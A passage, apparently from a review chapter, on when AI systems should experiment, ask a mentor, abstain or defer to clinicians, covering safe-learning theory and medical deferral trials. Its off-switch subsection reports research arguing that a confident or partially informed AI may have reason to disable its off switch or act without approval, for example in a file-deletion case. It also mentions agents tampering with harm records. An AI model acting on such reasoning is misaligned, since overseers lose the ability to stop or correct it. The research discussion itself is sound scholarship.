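A common rule is to choose the experiment with the greatest expected information. Here that means randomizing B, because one large experiment on B would identify the graph. But if the decision depends only on whether A affects C, randomizing A settles it directly. Randomizing C gives as much information about the graph as randomizing A does, but it may leave the decision open.

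The number of experiments needed grows slowly with the number of variables. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Eberhardt and colleagues showed that log₂N + 1 experiments are enough to identify all the causal relations among N variables, and are necessary in the worst case. That means 4 experiments for 8 variables and about 11 for 1,000, provided each experiment can randomize many variables at once. Few hospitals could do that, although a biology laboratory might.

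Choosing each experiment based on earlier results can reduce the number needed. If randomizing A changes B and C, the graph must be A→B→C and no second experiment is necessary. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) applies this idea to systems with feedback loops, choosing targets to eliminate as many of the remaining graphs as possible. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) describes work on the trade-off when experiments have to run in a few batches, which gives fewer chances to adapt.

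An analyst can also ask an expert about an arrow. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) chooses these questions by expected information too, and allows for wrong answers. If an expert is right 80% of the time about whether A directly affects B, the answer provides about 0.25 bits of information, roughly a quarter as much as randomizing A. Asking the expert may still be better if the experiment would take a year.

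### Asking for one more fact about a patient

More data can also mean another fact about the current patient, which is worth having only if some possible answer would change the decision. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether language models can judge this. They gave smaller versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT 50 synthetic medical cases, each shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence, without telling the models how much remained. Each model could make a diagnosis, ask for another fact or defer to a clinician. The three models disagreed about what to do in 137 of the 200 situations.

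Even when the models had already seen everything, Qwen asked for more in 50% of cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. Qwen also didn't clearly choose useful questions. It diagnosed correctly 44% of the time after receiving the fact it had chosen and 38% after a random fact, a difference that could be due to chance. Yang and Wu drew only one random fact for each case, so they could have missed a small advantage.

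### When an experiment is too risky

A calculation of average value can justify an experiment that does serious harm to a few participants for the benefit of many later patients. In the example at the start of this section, treatment has a 2.5% chance of lowering recovery by about 8 points or more. That risk may be acceptable if patients who don't recover can try something else next month, and unacceptable if they die. Stopping a trial early when harm appears offers little protection if the harm is irreversible or takes years to show.

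Jesson and colleagues designed Causal-BALD for cases where assigning treatments would be too risky or even lethal, but it still needs patients who received each treatment. Such patients may not exist. Gutman and colleagues note that when clear guidelines determine the treatment, the records contain almost no data on the alternative. The same guidelines can make a trial hard to justify.

Deferring to a doctor or a safe default is the only option left when the inner range includes both positive and negative values, nobody can record a helpful new variable, and an experiment is too risky. The same applies when a study would be worthwhile but the patient needs a decision today.

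## Agents that ask for help before irreversible mistakes

Most of the rules so far treat each case separately. But a system that drives a car, or manages a patient's treatment for years, makes a long series of decisions, and small risks add up. If it avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 at each step, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. To raise that chance to 0.99, its risk per step can be at most about 1 in 100,000.

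Most learning algorithms try every action and keep the ones that work. This makes sense only if later successes can make up for early mistakes, which is impossible after a fatal crash. An agent that can't experiment has to get its information elsewhere, for example from a person who already acts safely.

### A limited number of questions

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces T situations in a row. In each one, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities over the T situations is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never observes the probabilities, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

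Ideally, as T grows, the agent's regret and the share of situations it asks about would both approach zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general. For any agent that asks about a share of situations approaching zero, there are problems where its regret approaches 1, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

To see why, suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. Which action is safe varies unpredictably from section to section, so asking about one reveals nothing about the others. An agent that faces a million situations and asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will choose the wrong action about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%.

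The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. The class of policies that treat everyone above some temperature cutoff has VC dimension 1, because no cutoff treats a patient at 38° but not one at 39°. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both go to zero when the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in a few places. The same result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite.

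### When the algorithm asks

The algorithm gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following. At each step it picks one of them at random, according to the weights, and considers the action that policy proposes. It asks the mentor:

- occasionally at random, to update the weights;
- whenever the mentor has not chosen the proposed action in a similar enough situation that the algorithm asked about before.

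The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check for similarity limits how much harm each mistake can do. This relies on an assumption called local generalization. If μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and π is the mentor's policy, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.01, copying what the mentor did in x′ adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk.

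In a second paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size in millimetres would be a bad measure of similarity, and the agent would need one that put the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know L, but it needs accurate distances. Plaut and colleagues compare having accurate distances to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which remains an open problem. In Doyle's tests on twins, for example, dropout uncertainty detected such cases little better than guessing.

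Both papers measure the agent against its mentor, so the guarantee is worth little if the mentor is careless.

### Mistakes that change everything afterwards

The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards, in an environment where some actions make others permanently unavailable. Its simplest example is the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and an agent with no prior knowledge can't tell which is which without trying one.

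Some earlier definitions of regret compared the agent with a better policy only in the situations the agent had reached. An agent stuck in Hell then counted as a success, since no action there does better. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor that acts separately from the same starting point, so an agent that enters Hell while its mentor enters Heaven has almost the maximum possible regret. They prove that average regret per step and the rate at which the agent asks for help can still both go to zero.

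However, the rate may fall very slowly. Ignoring constants, their limit on the number of questions over T steps is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. For a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from a set of recorded decisions could reduce the number considerably.

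### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent that can either follow an existing policy or do nothing. Doing nothing always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its reward changes gradually as situations become less similar to that one.

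The algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation. It divides the region into small cells and acts in each cell until the results show that acting there does harm. For T steps, the region's radius is ln T, or about 7 for 1,000 steps and 14 for a million. If the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, average regret goes to zero as T grows. If every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can bring average regret to zero, because the agent has no safe way to learn whether acting would help.

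This algorithm still learns from bad results, so any that occur inside the trusted region have to be tolerable. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model no single loss is catastrophic if the agent runs for long enough, which is not true of a death. The agent also needs a safe way to do nothing, which is missing in some situations, such as driving in the fast lane of a motorway.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

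Another approach keeps many models of the world and takes the pessimistic ones seriously. Suppose an agent has three models and can take its usual action or a new one:

| Model | Probability | Reward, usual action | Reward, new action | Risk of harm, new action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20% |
| C | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |

An agent that maximized its expected reward would choose the new action, which earns 0.82 on average compared with 0.59. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers the most probable models, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds β, and chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected reward among them. With β = 0.95, it considers A and B. It chooses the usual action, which earns at least 0.5 under both, because the new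 one might earn only 0.1.

To decide whether to ask its mentor for help, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. The agent asks for help when this exceeds its own worst-case earnings by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.8, the agent's worst case is 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks with probability 0.15. It always asks when its worst case is zero.

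Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks less and less often. They also prove that, if β is high enough, it will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad. For any such event, its set of models includes one that matches the true model except that all rewards stop forever once the event happens. Until then, both models fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. As long as the agent considers the model in which rewards stop, causing the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks.

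The β required can be very close to 1. If the true model starts with a probability of 0.01 and its twin starts with a tenth of that, a 95% guarantee requires β = 0.99995. The theorem also applies to good events that have never happened, such as the first cure of a disease. The calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a set of models to check actions that another system proposes. A model counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every more probable model. An action's estimated risk is the highest risk that any plausible model assigns to it. With α = 0.05, models A and B are plausible, and the new action's estimated risk is 20%. If the limit is 5%, the check blocks the action, although the average risk over all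 three models is 3.3%.

If α is less than δ times the true model's initial probability, then with probability 1 − δ this estimate is at least as high as the true risk at every step. For example, if the true model's initial probability is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, α has to be below 0.0005. Model C is then plausible too, and the estimated risk rises to 60%.

Bengio and colleagues tested the check in a simulated game with ten possible actions, where too high a reward caused an explosion that ended the game. With a small α, the check blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward, while with α close to 1 it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging the risk over the models, so this experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the worst case. Even a check that used the true risks failed often when it allowed a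 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

### If the true model is missing

Both guarantees require the true model to be in the set. If it is not, Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer applies, because it builds a twin from the true model. In the approach by Bengio and colleagues, with independent data, probability concentrates on the models whose predictions are closest to the truth. These can be accurate about everyday outcomes and badly wrong about a rare harm. For example, if A, B and C all leave out an allergy, even the most pessimistic of them may underestimate the danger, and more everyday data may only make the agent more confident.

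Cohen and Hutter include every model that a computer could in principle simulate. This makes it a mild assumption that the set contains the true model, but it also makes the calculation impossible in practice. A realistic system will use a much smaller set.

Models that make the same predictions about all the data but different predictions about harm are less of a problem. Bengio and colleagues compare a model in which harm means actual harm with one in which it means recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two. With a small enough α, both stay plausible, so an agent could avoid tampering with the records if tampering is harmful under the first model. Using only the most probable model lacks this advantage, because that model might be the wrong one.

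### The off-switch game

The agents described so far ask for help because their designers told them to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would choose to let a human stop it. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow or stop it. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure whether the action is good.

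Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human stops the action whenever it is bad. The difference of 3 is the value of perfect information from the previous section.

If the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, which beats acting only if e is below 0.3. In this example, a robot that favours acting should wait if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it should wait only for a human who is wrong less than 5% of the time. If it is certain, any chance of human error is a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that disabling the switch is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler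 to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

The result offers little protection when a robot is confidently wrong, which is when people most need the off switch. A robot that learns more about what people want also has less reason to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, with an imperfectly rational human, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. It concludes that developers should not build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

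*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that even when the human is perfectly rational, an AI may have a reason to disable its off switch if each side sees only part of the situation. For example, suppose an AI plans to delete some files and knows that a backup exists. If it can't show the human that the backup exists, the human would sensibly stop the deletion, so the AI does better by not waiting for approval.

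*The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews further objections. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted that a robot with another source of the same information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, then decide. Milli and colleagues showed that a robot can serve an imperfectly rational person better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their orders. Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, a design that does not require uncertainty about goals.

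### Asking before the harm appears

An agent that decides to ask for help also has to ask early enough. Suppose a patient seems well, but each month on the current drug brings a 10% chance of permanent damage, which scores −50 points. Consulting a specialist scores −3 points and would prevent the damage. Waiting a month before asking loses an expected 0.1 × 50 = 5 points from damage, plus 3 points for the consultation if the patient is still well.

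A rule based only on immediate results would miss this. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (its rule is described in an earlier section) tested the problem in a simulation where the AI's policy made bad choices in states that still looked fine, which led to losses later. When deferring carried no penalty, a short-sighted version of the method deferred only once the patient had reached the bad state, while the full version deferred earlier, in the states that led there.

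The table shows the average total reward for each policy, and how often the two versions deferred:

| Policy | Simulated patients | Diabetes simulator | HIV records, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| Expert alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 |
| Short-sighted deferral | 5.6 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) |
| Full method | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) |

In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, looking ahead made little difference for diabetes, where the effects of treatment appear quickly, but a large difference for HIV. Even for HIV, the full method was not clearly better than the expert alone. The "experts" were computed policies or standard treatments, so the results don't show how well a doctor would handle the cases.

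### Robots and language-model agents that ask

KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues presented in 2023, applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. The model lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every step above a cutoff, acts if only one is left, and otherwise asks a person. If a person tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, it should keep both options and ask which bowl they mean.

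The cutoff comes from tasks with known answers. With 19 such tasks and a 90% target, it is the second-lowest probability the model gave to a correct step. If the cutoff is 0.15 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, the robot asks for help because both are above the cutoff. As with other conformal methods, the guarantee is an average over tasks like those used for calibration. The guarantee is also weak protection against irreversible mistakes. A 99.9% target requires at least 999 calibration tasks, and a robot that exactly met it would have only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 independent tasks without a miss.

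Language-model agents now ask questions during ordinary work. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This shows that the agent stops by itself, but not whether it stops at the right moments. Testing that would require checking the steps where it did not ask and judging whether a question would have prevented a mistake.

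Yang and Wu's test on medical cases, described in the previous section, came closer to measuring this. The three small models in the test differed widely in how readily they asked for help, so a rule that relies on the model to decide when it needs help could work very differently if the model is changed.

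## What happens when the human takes over

Deferring a case helps only if the person who receives it does better than the model would have done. A person's average accuracy doesn't settle this, because systems mostly defer hard cases. Suppose a model keeps 800 of 1,000 cases and defers the other 200:

| Cases | Doctor right | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| 800 kept | 97% | 94% |
| 200 deferred | 60% | 66% |
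| All 1,000 | 89.6% | 88.4% |

The doctor is more accurate overall. But if the model decides the 800 cases and the doctor decides the 200, accuracy is 87.2%, which is lower than either would achieve alone.

### Measuring the effect of deferring

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) treats deferring as an action and defines its effect as the change in the chance of a right answer. If the model also answers the deferred cases in the background, and the right answers later become known, both potential outcomes are available for every deferred case. The effect is then the human's accuracy on those cases minus the model's, here 60 − 66 = −6 points.

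Evaluations usually report how much deferring changes the accuracy of the whole system, which is the effect on deferred cases multiplied by the share of cases deferred. When deferring lowers accuracy by 6 points on the 20% of cases deferred, overall accuracy falls by 1.2 points (−6 × 0.2 = −1.2). A 30-point gain on the 1% of cases deferred would raise overall accuracy by only 0.3 points.

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on one synthetic and four real datasets. On a set of object photographs, people were about 2 percentage points more accurate than the model across all cases, but 27 points more accurate on the 10% of cases that the most accurate method deferred to them. The figures for hate-speech detection were similar. On galaxy images, deferring more than about a third of cases made the answers worse. Deferring a fifth or a tenth seemed to help, but the gains were not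 significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

On chest X-rays, deferring a fifth of cases to a human raised accuracy on those cases by 21 points. The gain was 26 points for men, and smaller and not statistically significant for women. The result for women doesn't rule out a benefit, so Palomba and colleagues' conclusion that deferring benefits men but not women is too strong.

### When the model's answer is missing

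An analyst may not have the model's answers for the deferred cases, perhaps because running it is expensive or its owner won't release them. The analyst can then compare cases just above the threshold for deferring, which a doctor decides, with cases just below it, which the model decides. If the doctor is right on 84% of the first group and the model on 78% of the second, deferring raises accuracy by about 6 percentage points at the threshold. This regression discontinuity design assumes that neither the doctor's accuracy nor the model's would jump at the threshold if the same one decided the cases on both sides, an assumption that data can refute but not confirm.

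The estimate applies only at the threshold and is mainly useful for deciding whether to move it. A positive effect is a reason to defer more cases, and a negative one to defer fewer. The effect should be about zero at the threshold with the highest accuracy, so a zero there doesn't imply that deferring is useless. Palomba and colleagues found this pattern in their synthetic data. In the real data, most of the local estimates were not significant, partly because few test cases lay near the threshold.

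The comparison at the threshold also works for treatment decisions, which have no recorded right answer, if the analyst uses patients' outcomes instead. A hospital could also randomly assign each flagged patient's decision to the doctor or the model. Suppose the two disagree on a fifth of flagged patients, and the doctor's choice raises recovery by 10 points among those patients. The average gain across all flagged patients is then 2 points, and a trial would need about 20,000 of them to detect it reliably. If the hospital first asks for the doctor's choice and randomizes only the patients on whom the two disagree, it needs to randomize about 800 patients, out of 4,000 flagged.

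### From stored records to screening trials

Google DeepMind and Google Research (2023) introduced CoDoC, which chooses between a predictive model's reading of a medical image and the clinicians' reading. It uses only the model's confidence, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis in past cases to learn the ranges of confidence in which clinicians were right more often than the model. On British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial models.

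These tests replayed stored readings, so they could not measure how clinicians would behave after a system had singled out a case for them. Researchers have since tested other ways of sharing the work in prospective studies. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports one such study, a Swedish trial that randomized 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists.

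*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier report on the trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. An AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists saw every score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could also see marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%.

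| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI support. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance, but the result meets the trial's requirement of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

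The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% should be interpreted with caution. AI-supported reading found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports only 11 fewer cancers between screenings (82 compared with 93). Unless chance explains the gap, most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found after the two-year follow-up, or never. Early detection helps if a cancer is dangerous, but leads to needless treatment if it would never have caused symptoms. In the interim results, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not invaded the surrounding tissue.

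The risk score comes from a predictive model, not a causal one. It estimates how likely an examination is to show cancer, but the best use of a second radiologist depends on how much a second reading would change the result. The two are probably correlated for most cancers, but less so for the ones radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version of the system gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings.

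The Swedish trial also can't separate the effect of routing from the effects of the scores, the marks and the recall instruction. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes other studies that provide some evidence on these separate effects. In a Korean study where one radiologist read each examination, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 without any routing. In another trial, one radiologist with AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. A radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, so its results don't support letting the system clear women by itself.

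### Limiting a person's choices

A system can narrow the human's choices instead of handing over the whole decision. It can do this with a prediction set, a short list of answers that a conformal method can build to contain the right one with a chosen probability. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted blurry images into 16 categories. People were right 76% of the time on their own, and the classifier that produced the sets was right 85% of the time.

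One version of the system required people to choose from the set, while another also let them choose an answer outside it. People were more accurate at every competitive setting when they had to stay within the set. Those who could leave it sometimes found a right answer that the set had omitted, but more often they chose a wrong answer when the set contained the right one.

A restriction can still harm someone who would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define counterfactual harm as the share of cases in which a person is right unaided but would have been wrong with the system. For example, suppose people answer 1,000 questions without help:

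| | Set contains the right answer | Set omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 720 | 40 |
| Wrong alone | 200 | 40 |

If the sets help people answer 130 of the 200 correctly and the 720 stay right, accuracy rises from 76% to 85%. But the system causes 40 new errors, so the harm is 4%.

That figure assumes that nobody in the group of 720 would be misled by a shorter list that still contains the right answer. No experiment can confirm this, because nobody can answer the same question for the first time both with and without the list. A weaker assumption is that shortening the list never lowers people's average accuracy on a question when the right answer stays on it. Experiments can test this, and it held in the study of 2,751 people except perhaps on very easy images. But the weaker assumption implies only that the harm is between 4% and 24%, because up to 200 of the 720 could switch from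 a right answer to a wrong one if enough others switched from wrong to right.

Straitouri and colleagues use people's unaided answers to choose how long the lists should be. Under the stronger assumption, a designer who wants harm of at most 5% needs (number harmed + 1)/(number of cases + 1) to be at most 0.05. With 40 harmed in 1,000 cases, the result is 41/1,001, or about 4.1%, so these lists are acceptable. In their experiments, any narrowing of the choices caused some harm, and the lists with the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm.

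The participants were online workers who had the same images as the classifier. A doctor may have information the classifier lacks, and would then lose more by having to choose from its list.

### Combining two lists

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the person's own list instead. The model removes answers with a very low predicted probability and adds answers with a high enough one, using a separate cutoff for each. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia or bronchitis, and the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.50, heart failure 0.35 and bronchitis 0.03. If the cutoff is 0.05 for keeping an answer and 0.30 for adding one, the model removes bronchitis and adds heart failure, so the combined list is pneumonia and heart failure.

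The two cutoffs come from past cases. One limits how often the model removes a right answer that the person listed, and the other limits how often it fails to add a right answer that the person missed. Noorani and colleagues prove that, for any pair of these limits, two such cutoffs give the shortest lists on average.

On very noisy images, people's two most common answers included the right one 80% of the time. Lists that combined human and model input included it 90% of the time and averaged 1.5 answers, while the model's own lists averaged 1.65 answers at the same accuracy. On synthetic medical cases, GPT-5 raised the share of lists with the right diagnosis from 87% to 93% and shortened the average list from 1.95 to 1.65 diagnoses. The weaker GPT-4o also reached 93% but lengthened the average list to 3.14 diagnoses.

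The "human" lists in the medical test came from a rule-based diagnostic program, so no doctor took part. The experiments also didn't measure what anyone would decide after seeing a combined list. People might change the lists they propose once they know a model will edit them. A second version of the method allows for this by adjusting the cutoffs after each case, but it needs to be given the right answer every time, which is impossible for a counterfactual.

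### Why people may do worse than their records suggest

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. People who check a machine's suggestions this way catch far fewer errors than we would expect from their accuracy when working alone.

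A machine's influence can also be useful. According to Medical Device Network, the researchers in the Swedish trial think that risk scores introduce a beneficial bias, making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women in the low-risk group and less likely to overlook cancer in the high-risk group. The overall results are consistent with this. But a low score could also make a radiologist careless about a cancer the system has missed.

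Too many alerts cause the opposite problem, because people learn to dismiss them. Lång and colleagues note that earlier studies found close to 90% of screen-detected cancers among examinations with the top score. At the trial's detection rate, about 5 in 100 women in that group would be found to have cancer, so a radiologist who dismissed every warning would be right about 95% of the time. The trial showed radiologists marks on only the riskiest 30% of examinations, partly to avoid disturbing them.

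Deferring more cases can also make the human less accurate, because each case gets less time. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the cases it might defer, and a doctor is right on 80% with ten minutes for each but only 68% with five. If the doctor has 200 minutes, deferring 20 cases produces two more right answers than leaving them to the model, while deferring 40 produces about one fewer. Palomba and colleagues assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the result of another, which is false when cases share a doctor's limited time. An effect measured at one deferral rate may therefore not hold at a higher one.

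People may also lose skills they no longer practise. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect precancerous growths. In procedures without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The result is still a good reason to keep measuring people's unaided accuracy, and to give them some ordinary cases as well as the hard ones.

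The person who takes over may lack information that earlier clinicians had at the bedside, or that the model has now. A message that reads only "please review" doesn't supply it. Palomba and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues on identifying animals in photographs, in which how the system communicated its decision to defer affected people's performance.

### Whether showing uncertainty helps

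One remedy is to show people how uncertain the model is. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) examines when advice from a model improves a person's decision. In existing data, people identified fraudulent emails correctly 79% of the time without advice and 76% with a model's suggested answer. On noisy images, accuracy was 77% without advice and 85% with prediction sets, though these figures come from separate experiments with different participants.

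The method estimates how much advice would lower a person's chance of error on each case, and shows the advice only where the expected benefit is large enough. On the recorded email decisions, this raised accuracy to 81%. Advice doesn't necessarily help on hard cases, and showing it where a classifier was least certain never did better than showing none.

They then ran two new experiments with 545 people in total, comparing advice chosen by this method with advice that people requested themselves. On images, where the advice was a prediction set, accuracy was 80% with the method and 77% with requests. On emails, it was 82% and 83%, not a significant difference. People followed 96% of the email advice they requested but only 85% of the unrequested email advice. If they had always followed the unrequested advice, their accuracy would have been 85%, so on this task they relied on the model too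 little.

Neither experiment had a group without advice, and neither compared a model's answer with the same answer plus a measure of its uncertainty, so we can't tell from them whether showing the uncertainty helps. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning doctors, in each case, to see no advice, a recommendation, or a recommendation with its uncertainty interval. For treatment decisions, the hospital would have to judge the results by how patients fared, because agreement with the model is not evidence that a decision was right.
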